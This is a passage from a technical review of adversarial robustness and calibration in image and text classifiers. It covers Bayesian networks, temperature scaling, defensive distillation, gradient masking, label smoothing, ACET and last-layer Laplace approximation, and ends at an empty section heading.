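Suppose people rely on a 101st feature, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 or −2. The attacker may also shift this feature by 0.6. The table compares the exact posterior based on all 101 features with the one based on the 101st alone.

| Features used | Calibration | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (budget 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
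| All 101 | Perfect | 99.98% | 4% |
| Only the 101st | Perfect | 97.7% | 91.9% |

A perfectly calibrated classifier can thus have very low or fairly high robustness. The more accurate classifier is less robust because it also uses the many weak features that the attacker can shift together. A density check could help in this version, because attacked inputs from class +1 average 1.4 in the 101st feature, 3.4 standard deviations above the mean of the class they are made to resemble.

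The classifier that performs best under attack is not necessarily the one with the most accurate probabilities. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) treats the two as solutions to different minimisation problems, although their decision boundaries lie close together in many of her examples.

### Idealised models without confident errors

Uncertainty is more useful where there are no natural data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the input space, but can have them if the data leave gaps. A classifier that was always unsure in the gaps could refuse to answer there.

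Gal and Smith (2018) use this idea in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* to prove that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. They count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the classifier is confident in the wrong class, for instance with a probability above 90%.

One condition, on coverage, is that the network must fit every training input perfectly and give the same output after any transformation that leaves the true class unchanged. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres, each forming one class. If a network's output does not change under rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough for it to classify both spheres correctly.

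Because the network's output is continuous, its prediction stays correct and confident within a small ball around each training input. The other condition is that outside all these balls, the epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, exceeds 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90% to 10% split.

The proof then takes two steps:

- Inside a ball, the prediction is correct, so there is no adversarial example.
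- Outside the balls, the entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information and therefore exceeds 0.47 bits. With two classes, neither can then have a probability above 90%, so there is no confident error.

The theorem does not protect the label. An attacker may change the prediction from "cat" at 99% confidence to "dog" at 85%, and by this definition the attack has failed. The guarantee is useful only if the system refuses every prediction below 90%. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it rules out confident predictions everywhere outside the balls. Continuity guarantees that the balls exist, but not that they are large enough to contain every change within the attacker's budget. If they are small, the system may have to refuse many slightly altered images that a person could still recognise.

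Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown that such a network exists. Some Bayesian models become uncertain too slowly with distance, or not at all. Listing all the transformations that leave the class of a real photograph unchanged is also very hard, and a network that lacks some of them may reject valid images.

They tested the idea under nearly ideal conditions, using artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 whose density they could calculate. They drew the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approaches the exact Bayesian distribution. The table shows the share of labels changed by an iterative gradient attack and by random noise of the same size.

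| Network | Budget | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (HMC) | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| Bayesian (HMC) | 0.2 | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% |

The Bayesian network's uncertainty also rose under attack, which is consistent with the theorem. But the attack computed each gradient from one fresh draw of the weights, which is weaker than attacking the average prediction, so the result may overstate the network's robustness.

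Approximations that need less computation clearly violated the uncertainty condition. Gal and Smith examined dropout, which imitates a Bayesian network by randomly switching off units. They found "holes" far from the data where the network was confident although HMC was uncertain, and used them to generate meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence. An ensemble of dropout networks had fewer holes, but some remained.

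### Gradients that cancel

A different argument for Bayesian networks concerns the attacker's gradient. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, consider an infinitely wide network with unlimited training data. They argue that the gradient of the loss, averaged over the Bayesian distribution of weights, is zero at almost every point on the data manifold:

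E[∇ₓ L(x, w)] = 0

The argument starts from networks that classify everything on the manifold perfectly. Their loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so the gradient can only point away from it. For each network with such a gradient, another network fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient. If the prior (the distribution of weights before training) favours neither network, both count equally in the average and their gradients cancel.

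For example, suppose the feature x₂ is zero in all training data, like a corner pixel that is always black, and the class depends on x₁. Two networks compute the logits x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂, so their outputs are the same on all the training data. At x₁ = 0.2, an attacker with access to only the first network lowers x₂ by 0.1, which changes that network's logit from 0.2 to −0.3 and flips its label. The second network's logit rises to 0.7. The two networks' average probability for the correct class is still 55%, so the label based on the average doesn't change. At the original input, the gradient of this average with respect to x₂ is zero, so an attacker can't use it to choose which way to change x₂.

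Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a proof that the opposite network exists, from which they had conjectured the cancellation. They then prove the cancellation under more specific assumptions. As a Bayesian network grows wider, it approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average has an explicit formula:

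mean(x) = Σₗ cₗ · K(x, xₗ)

K is a kernel that measures similarity to each training input, and the constants cₗ do not depend on x. If the manifold is flat, a direction perpendicular to it is perpendicular to every training input, and the derivative of the mean in that direction is zero.

In some cases, this protection extends beyond the gradient. With the kernel exp(−γd²), where d is distance, a perpendicular step of length δ multiplies every term in the sum by exp(−γδ²). The mean shrinks toward zero but never changes sign, however long the step. Such a model would become less confident farther from the data without changing its label, which is what advocates of Bayesian networks hope for.

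A small experiment by Bortolussi and colleagues supports the theorem. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on data along a line in two dimensions. The average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.013 for the HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one, while the gradient along the line was above 1 for both.

Real classifiers depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | What happens in practice |
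|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit on the whole manifold | Leaves no gradient along the manifold | Networks misclassify some ordinary test images |
| Infinite width | Makes the opposite networks available, or gives the Gaussian process formula | Networks are finite, and no rigorous test measures how close they are to the limit |
| Suitable prior and exact Bayesian weights | Gives opposite networks equal weight | Most methods only approximate these weights |
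| Flat manifold (2022 proof) | Makes one direction perpendicular to all training inputs | The cancellation may be only approximate on curved manifolds |

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, which is hard to achieve even with a great deal of data. Gal and Smith discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. An attack restricted to points on the spheres still found errors. The theorem assumes there are no such errors, and averaging networks would not remove an error that most of them share.

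Exact Bayesian weights also take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand weights, although Carbone and colleagues applied it to a network with about 1.8 million. Other kinds of averaging may not help. Carbone and colleagues expect no protection from averaging networks trained on random resamples of the data, because these differ along the manifold, not perpendicular to it.

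Bortolussi and colleagues stress that individual gradients generally still vary where their average is zero, so averaging a finite number of draws leaves a remainder. With 100 independent draws, the remainder is typically about a tenth the size of a single network's gradient. FGSM takes a full step however small the remainder is. Both papers therefore concede that the theorem does not guarantee robustness for a finite network.

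The theorem also describes the gradient only at points on the manifold. PGD's random starting point is almost certainly off the manifold, where the average gradient can be nonzero. Bortolussi and colleagues add that the theorem covers only attacks that use gradients. Even if the gradient is zero at the original image, there may still be an error nearby, so a tester could mistake the zero gradient for robustness, as with gradient masking.

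Feng and colleagues accept the mathematics but do not think it explains the robustness reported in the accompanying experiments. That robustness disappeared when they corrected the attacks.

### Detecting attacks and classifying them

None of these arguments guarantees that a real network's label will withstand an attack, but a repaired classifier might still be useful if it refused attacked inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that robust refusal is closely tied to robust classification.

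He defines a detector as a classifier that may refuse to answer, so any classifier with an uncertainty threshold is a detector. A detector is robust on an image at budget ε if it classifies the original correctly and either refuses or correctly classifies each altered version within ε. Refusing the original counts as an error.

Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at half the budget. The classifier handles an input as follows:

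1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose an original cat image lies at 0 on a line, and a detector is robust there with ε = 0.2. An attacker moves the image to 0.1, and the detector refuses it. The new classifier searches between 0 and 0.2 and finds an accepted input, because the original is in that range. Every input in the range is at most 0.2 from the original, so the detector can only label it "cat" or refuse it, and the classifier therefore answers "cat".

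The same argument works for any distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). It does not apply to some other attacks, such as stickers measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover.

The search is computationally intractable in general when the detector is a deep network, so the theorem does not provide a practical robust classifier. It also does not show that detection is impossible, since a robust classifier may well exist.

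Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to judge whether published claims are plausible. The new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. He argues that data seems to limit current robustness more than computing power does, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. If so, a detector that implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has built deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be slow. Tramèr acknowledges that this step rests on evidence, not proof.

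He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the best results of the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. A detector by Feinman and colleagues, which used dropout uncertainty, had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 43% at a budget of 2.7, compared with 36% for the best classifier at half that budget. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not account for the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

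The option to refuse still has some value, because the theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can become a detector that is robust at ε if it refuses any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This detector also requires a search that takes a lot of computation, and its accuracy on ordinary images can fall to the original classifier's robust accuracy. Mathematically guaranteed results on CIFAR-10 fit this relation between ε/2 and ε. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a separate, efficient detector had 37% at 8/255.

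In the example with 100 features, no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3. The theorem implies that a detector that exceeded 50% at 0.6 would yield a classifier that exceeded 50% at 0.3, so no such detector exists, however good its uncertainty estimates are.

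## Experiments that change only the confidence

Most repairs change a classifier's weights as well as its confidence, so either change could explain a difference in robustness. Temperature scaling avoids this ambiguity because it changes only the confidence.

### Why temperature cannot protect the label

Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the logits of two classes, and let T be any positive temperature. If zᵢ is larger than zⱼ, then zᵢ/T is larger than zⱼ/T. The softmax raises e to each of these values and divides the results by the same sum, which also preserves their order. The predicted class is therefore the same at every temperature:

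argmaxᵢ softmax(z(x)/T)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x) for every input x and every T > 0

Temperature scaling leaves the predicted label unchanged on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, so an altered image that fools the classifier at one temperature fools it at every temperature. The set of successful label attacks is therefore the same before and after scaling, and so is the true robust accuracy, for any norm or perturbation budget.

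In the example with 100 features, the attack moved the average log-odds from 18 to −18. A temperature of 3 changes −18 to −6, which still gives the wrong class a probability of 99.75%. With only two classes, scaling also doesn't improve a refusal rule, because refusing every prediction below 90% confidence at T = 1 rejects the same inputs as refusing everything below 68% at T = 3. With more classes, scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, but it still doesn't change any labels.

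The distance to the nearest error stays the same too. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class y into class k as

ε ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. A temperature T divides both by T, so the ratio stays the same. In the earlier two-input example, the logit was 0.3 and the absolute weights added up to 5, so the attacker needed a change of 0.3/5 = 0.06. At T = 2, the attacker needs 0.15/2.5, which is also 0.06.

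### How a change of scale can stop an attack

Scaling leaves every adversarial example in place, but it can prevent an attack from finding them by saturating the softmax, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Dividing them by a temperature of 0.01 gives 400, 200 and 100, and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly 0, so FGSM and PGD have no direction in which to move the image.

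Ordinary temperature scaling usually has the opposite effect, because an overconfident classifier needs a temperature above 1. With two classes, the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the original log-odds is (1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the correct class. For log-odds of 18, raising T from 1 to 3 increases the attacker's gradient about 54,000 times, from about 0.000000015 to 0.0008.

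*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD with the ordinary loss left the network 78.9% accurate at every step size, because almost all entries of the gradient were zero. Switching to the Carlini-Wagner loss, which uses the logits directly, reduced accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the ordinary loss also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

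*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this remedy. Its attack rescales the logits at each step, using the gap between the two largest to choose the scale that minimises the worst rounding error. On the same defence, it reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 40.1%, close to AutoAttack's 39.8%. On 14 other CIFAR-10 defences, it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so the scale of the logits rarely matters this much.

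Several observations suggest that a network's gradients are masked:

- Many entries of the gradient are exactly zero.
- An attack with more steps does less damage than one with fewer.
- The result depends heavily on the step size, the starting point or the loss function.
- Adversarial examples made on another network do more damage than a direct attack.

The main remedies are rescaling the logits, using a loss based on differences between logits, or using an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack. None is sufficient in every case. The Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference-of-logits ratio doesn't depend on scale, but PGD with that loss still left the Atzmon network with 44% to 57% accuracy, depending on the settings.

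### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking by scale is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a protection against attacks. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high softmax temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to the training images at that temperature.
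3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also resisted FGSM.

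In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained why the attacks had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so training makes the logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, the distilled network therefore assigns almost all the probability to one class in every prediction. Distillation increases overconfidence rather than repairing it.

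Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before the softmax and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of digits as a class chosen in advance, altering 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits and altered 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker, but distillation gave no protection against this attack.

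The stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every image. In the original tests of defensive distillation, the success rate of attacks had fallen from 91% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to 100. When the new attack was run on networks trained over the same range, the size of the change it needed was unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05. Distilled networks required somewhat larger changes than ordinary ones, 0.60 instead of 0.33 in the ℓ2 norm for an average target class on CIFAR-10. FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by the temperature, and this result remained unexplained. Papernot and McDaniel later accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers can evade the defence.

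### Recalibrating text classifiers

Distillation changes the weights as well as the scale. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner experiment that changed only the temperature. They took a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative and made an extremely overconfident copy and an extremely underconfident one. By the proof above, all three versions have the same adversarial examples.

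They then ran four standard text attacks. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. These attacks measure how much each edit changes the predicted probability, so they get little guidance if it hardly moves.

The attacker can restore that guidance by using a different temperature during the search. One way to choose the temperature, calibration, is ordinary temperature scaling. A slower way is to try different temperatures and keep the one at which an attack does the most damage. In both cases, Raina and colleagues tested the resulting texts on the unmodified classifier. The table shows its accuracy under attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.0% for all versions.

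| Version and attacker's method | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct attack | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident, direct attack | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, calibration | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Underconfident, direct attack | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident, calibration | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
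| Underconfident, temperature search | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Overconfidence reduced PWWS's success rate from 77% to 33%, and calibration brought it back to 77%. Calibration did not help with the underconfident copy, where only the temperature search removed the apparent gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues suggest that a suitable temperature is harder for the calibration algorithm to find when the logits need enlarging, because it must lie between 0 and 1.

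Developers can create the same false robustness by accident. One adversarial training method rescales its gradients during training, which raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.97%. The classifier's accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.1% before calibration but 23.1% after it, less than 3 points above the original classifier. Adversarial texts made by attacking the original classifier also lowered the accuracy, though not as far as calibration did.

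### High temperature during training

A temperature used only during training can affect robustness, because it influences the weights and can move the boundaries between classes. Raina and colleagues trained their classifier at a temperature of 200 and calibrated it before each attack. Its accuracy under PWWS was 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for a classifier trained at the usual temperature, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was one percentage point lower. PWWS still succeeded on 64% of the reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Raina and colleagues attribute the gain to larger gaps between the logits, but a larger gap helps only if the gradients do not grow in proportion. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) later included the method among the seven defences in its benchmark for text classifiers.

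In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report a far larger effect on images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at various temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1, with a budget of 8/255. Under twenty-step PGD, the network trained at T = 1 had 0% accuracy, while the one trained at T = 100 had 94.3%, almost equal to its 95.1% on ordinary images. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the T = 100 network's accuracy was only 37.3%.

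Most of this robustness is probably an illusion. Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at a temperature of 1 shows the network's true sensitivity, but using that temperature is also what saturated the outputs of distilled networks. In their own analysis, they find that the gradients are small and point toward all the wrong classes about equally, which makes it hard for an attack to find the best direction. They concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also set aside two attacks used in AutoAttack, the difference-of-logits ratio and FAB, arguing that these effectively choose a target.

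Even 37.3% is probably too high. The same Carlini-Wagner attack was evidently weak, since it left the ordinary network with 19.2% accuracy when PGD had reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Testing with rescaled logits would show how much of the gain is real.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the answers that a classifier learns to give. Instead of training it to give the correct class a probability of 1, the developer mixes in an equal share for every class:

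target = (1 − α) · (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) + α/K

With K = 10 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas in ordinary training a larger gap always lowers the loss.

In Shafahi and colleagues' formula, a smaller logit gap reduces robustness unless the gradients also shrink. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing does shrink the gradients and therefore helps at least against gradient-based attacks. Shafahi and colleagues measured both quantities on MNIST and found that the smaller gap outweighed the benefit of smaller gradients, so smoothing alone made the network slightly less robust.

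In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested label smoothing on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. They chose α = 0.9 because it gave the best results against PGD. This sets the target probability for the correct class at only 0.19. The network classified 94.7% of ordinary images correctly, so if it met that target, it was severely underconfident. The table compares its accuracy with that of an adversarially trained network.

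| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with the ordinary loss | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD with more varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Twenty-step PGD was less effective against the smoothed network than ten-step PGD, and transferred examples were far more effective than either. Both results are signs of gradient masking. Twenty-step PGD succeeded on 21% of the images, but an attack with better starting points succeeded on 99.8%.

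Saturation cannot be the cause here, because smoothing keeps the logits small. Fu and colleagues found that the attacks started in unhelpful directions and got stuck, and that larger steps and restarts from different points freed them. They did not find out why smoothing has this effect. Jiang and colleagues had attributed it to "imbalanced gradients". A margin loss has one term for the correct class and one for the highest-scoring wrong class, and if one term's gradient dominates, it can send the attack in a poor direction. Fu and colleagues consider this explanation too sweeping. AutoAttack can also miss errors of this kind. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an attack that treats the two terms separately was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

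Milder smoothing has given small gains in some settings. *DeepTrust* (2025) trained detectors of Android malware on labels mixed with another model's predictions. Detection under one type of attack improved when those predictions made up 10% or 20% of each label, but worsened when they made up a large share. Smoothed labels can also improve adversarial training, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). However, in the adversarial training method from *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), smoothing masked the gradients and inflated the measured robustness, so such gains also need testing with strong attacks.

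### Logit penalties

Other methods penalise the logits directly. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed clean logit pairing, which pushes the logits of different ordinary images closer together, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Shafahi and colleagues combined logit squeezing and label smoothing with random noise on the training images. They reported about 50% accuracy under repeated-step attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

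In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with each penalty and with noise, then searched for better PGD settings. The table gives the networks' accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
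| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10, with twice the usual budget, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. The penalties had made the loss uneven, with many local peaks where PGD stopped, so most starting points did not lead to a successful attack. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs did not solve the problem either, leaving the squeezed MNIST network 54.1% accurate with a single start.

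## Attack tests reported by the inventors of repairs

Temperature scaling cannot change a classifier's predicted label, but most other repairs can, because they alter the weights or architecture and may move the boundaries between classes. The inventors of several such repairs tested them against attacks. The tests differ in the attack's starting point, its goal and the criterion for success, so similar-sounding results can mean different things.

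### Errors with low confidence

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2014, on the small kernel classifier described earlier, a radial basis function network with no hidden layers. Each class has a unit whose output shrinks with the input's distance from a learned centre. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fooled the network on more than half of the MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Its confidence can fall below 10%, the minimum for the top class of a ten-class softmax, because its units compute their outputs separately and the outputs need not add up to one.

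Goodfellow and colleagues considered the low confidence the right response to an input that the network could not recognise. But they also noted that the units tolerate so little variation in their inputs that the network generalises poorly.

The large FGSM step may partly explain the result. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.25 moves the image a straight-line distance of 7, which can take it far from every centre. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as DeepFool, might have found errors closer to the training digits, where the outputs are larger.

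### ACET: low confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues wanted deep networks to lose confidence away from the data in a similar way. Their method, ACET, adds a second term to the training loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · E[max log pₖ(u)], with the maximum over all classes k and all u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training images. In the second term, the penalty, Z is a random noise image, u is any image within 0.3 of it, and pₖ(u) is the probability the network gives class k for u. The penalty is lowest when the network gives every class equal probability for every such u. Hein and colleagues made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. They approximated the maximum with 40 steps of PGD, used here to raise the network's confidence in any class. A simpler version, CEDA, applies the penalty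 only at the noise image.

The second term does not constrain the network near photographs, because a photograph and a noise image differ by more than 0.3 in many pixels. If the term protected the labels of photographs, it would do so as a side effect.

Hein and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they started from fresh noise images and used 200 steps of PGD to raise the confidence. In the other, they attacked real test images with 80 steps, using a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The table gives average confidences, and its last column shows how many attacked test images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ones. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

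| Training data | Optimised noise: ordinary network | Optimised noise: ACET | Attacked test images: ordinary network | Attacked test images: ACET | Attacked test images that ACET accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 78% |
| SVHN | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 98% |

On optimised noise, ACET's confidence is close to the ideal of 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. Its search during training matters, because CEDA, which lacks that search, still gave 98.5% confidence on such noise with its CIFAR-10 network.

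Part of this success could be due to gradient masking. If training has made the output uniform around a noise image, the gradient there is nearly zero, and PGD can stall even though there is a point elsewhere within the budget where the classifier is confident. Hein and colleagues observed that on CIFAR-100 the attack either raised the confidence to 100% or did not raise it at all, as one would expect if the attack sometimes had no gradient to follow. An attack without gradients, or one with many restarts, would help show whether gradient masking is responsible.

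The results on real images vary much more. A confidence threshold would stop 72% of the attacked house numbers but only about 2% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images, which on average still received higher confidence than ordinary ones. Hein and colleagues had hoped for some improvement, on the theory that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They still call the improvement "to some extent unexpected", because the training acts far from the data while adversarial examples stay close to the original images.

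ACET's inventors do not report how the network labelled the attacked images, so its robust accuracy is unknown. The attacked images, which had an average confidence of 0.37, could include some that the network still classifies correctly, some that it misclassifies with low confidence, and some on which the attack stalled. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 2.3, while an error that leaves the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. So when PGD ends at a nearly uniform prediction, either no confident error exists within the perturbation budget or the attack failed to find one.

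### A Gaussian on the last layer

ACET networks are also still overconfident far from the data, as the theorem about ReLU networks predicts. On CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues had to multiply a noise image by a median factor of 45 before the ACET network reached 99.9% confidence, compared with 8 for an ordinary network. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that treating only the last layer of a trained network as Bayesian does keep the confidence below a fixed limit.

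Their method, a last-layer Laplace approximation, replaces the final weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The curvature of the loss sets its width. If a small change in a weight makes the loss rise steeply, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. The method needs no retraining, and fitting it to a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. With two classes, the repaired log-odds are approximately

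z(x) = μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

Here φ(x) is the output of the layer before the last, μ holds the trained weights and Σ is their covariance. The numerator is the original log-odds. If an input moves far away along a ray, φ grows in proportion to the distance, and so do both the numerator and the square root. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence cannot approach 100%. Its limit is at most

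σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min(Σ)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

Suppose a network has a single feature φ with a trained weight of 2. The original network's confidence is 88% at φ = 1 and nearly 100% at φ = 10. With a weight variance of 1, the repaired network's confidence is 84% and 96% at those values, and it never exceeds 96.1%. A variance of 16 lowers the ceiling to 69%, but also lowers confidence at φ = 1 to 68%. The theorem guarantees that there is a ceiling, but it may still be high. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the variance by balancing accurate predictions on held-out images against low confidence on noise.

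The square root is always positive, so z has the same sign as the original log-odds. In the two-class case, the repair acts as a temperature that varies from input to input. It can change which inputs a system refuses, but it doesn't change the label of any image, attacked or not, so robust accuracy stays the same. With more classes, Kristiadi and colleagues average the predictions of 100 draws from the Gaussian, and their proof does not cover that case.

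On ordinary data, the repair reduced the CIFAR-10 network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 13.1% to 3.6%, the same as with temperature scaling. On MNIST, however, ECE rose slightly, from 6.7% to 6.9%.

Kristiadi and colleagues started their adversarial tests from 2,000 images of uniform noise. They used 40 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3, to raise the unrepaired network's confidence on these images, then fed the results to the repaired network. In one version the inputs stayed within the valid image range, while in the other the attack started from noise multiplied by 2,000 and the inputs could leave that range.

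| Training data | Valid images: unrepaired | Valid images: repaired | Far away: unrepaired | Far away: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.9% |

Far from the training data, the repair worked on three of the four datasets, as the theory suggests. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that it failed on MNIST because the variances were too small. Within the range of valid images, the repaired networks remained almost certain about optimised noise, although the attack had not targeted them. A direct attack could only raise that confidence. Extending the Gaussian to all layers lowered confidence on noise within that range to 91.3% on MNIST but hardly helped on the other datasets.

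These inputs are noise throughout, so they have no correct class and the test cannot measure robust accuracy. The column for far-away inputs therefore does not show resistance to adversarial examples in the usual sense.

Kristiadi and colleagues also ran the noise attack directly on ACET networks. Confidence stayed near its minimum on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100 but reached 78% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11% in the test by Hein and colleagues. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the later test used a separately trained network, noise without blurring and steps of 0.1 instead of 0.0075. Still, training a network to have low confidence around one kind of noise did not reliably lower its confidence around another.

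ACET and the Laplace approximation complement each other. On CIFAR-100, ACET alone gave 1.5% confidence on optimised noise within the image range but 99.7% on inputs far outside it. Adding the Laplace approximation left the first figure at 1.5% and reduced the second to 5.4%.

### Evidence instead of probabilities

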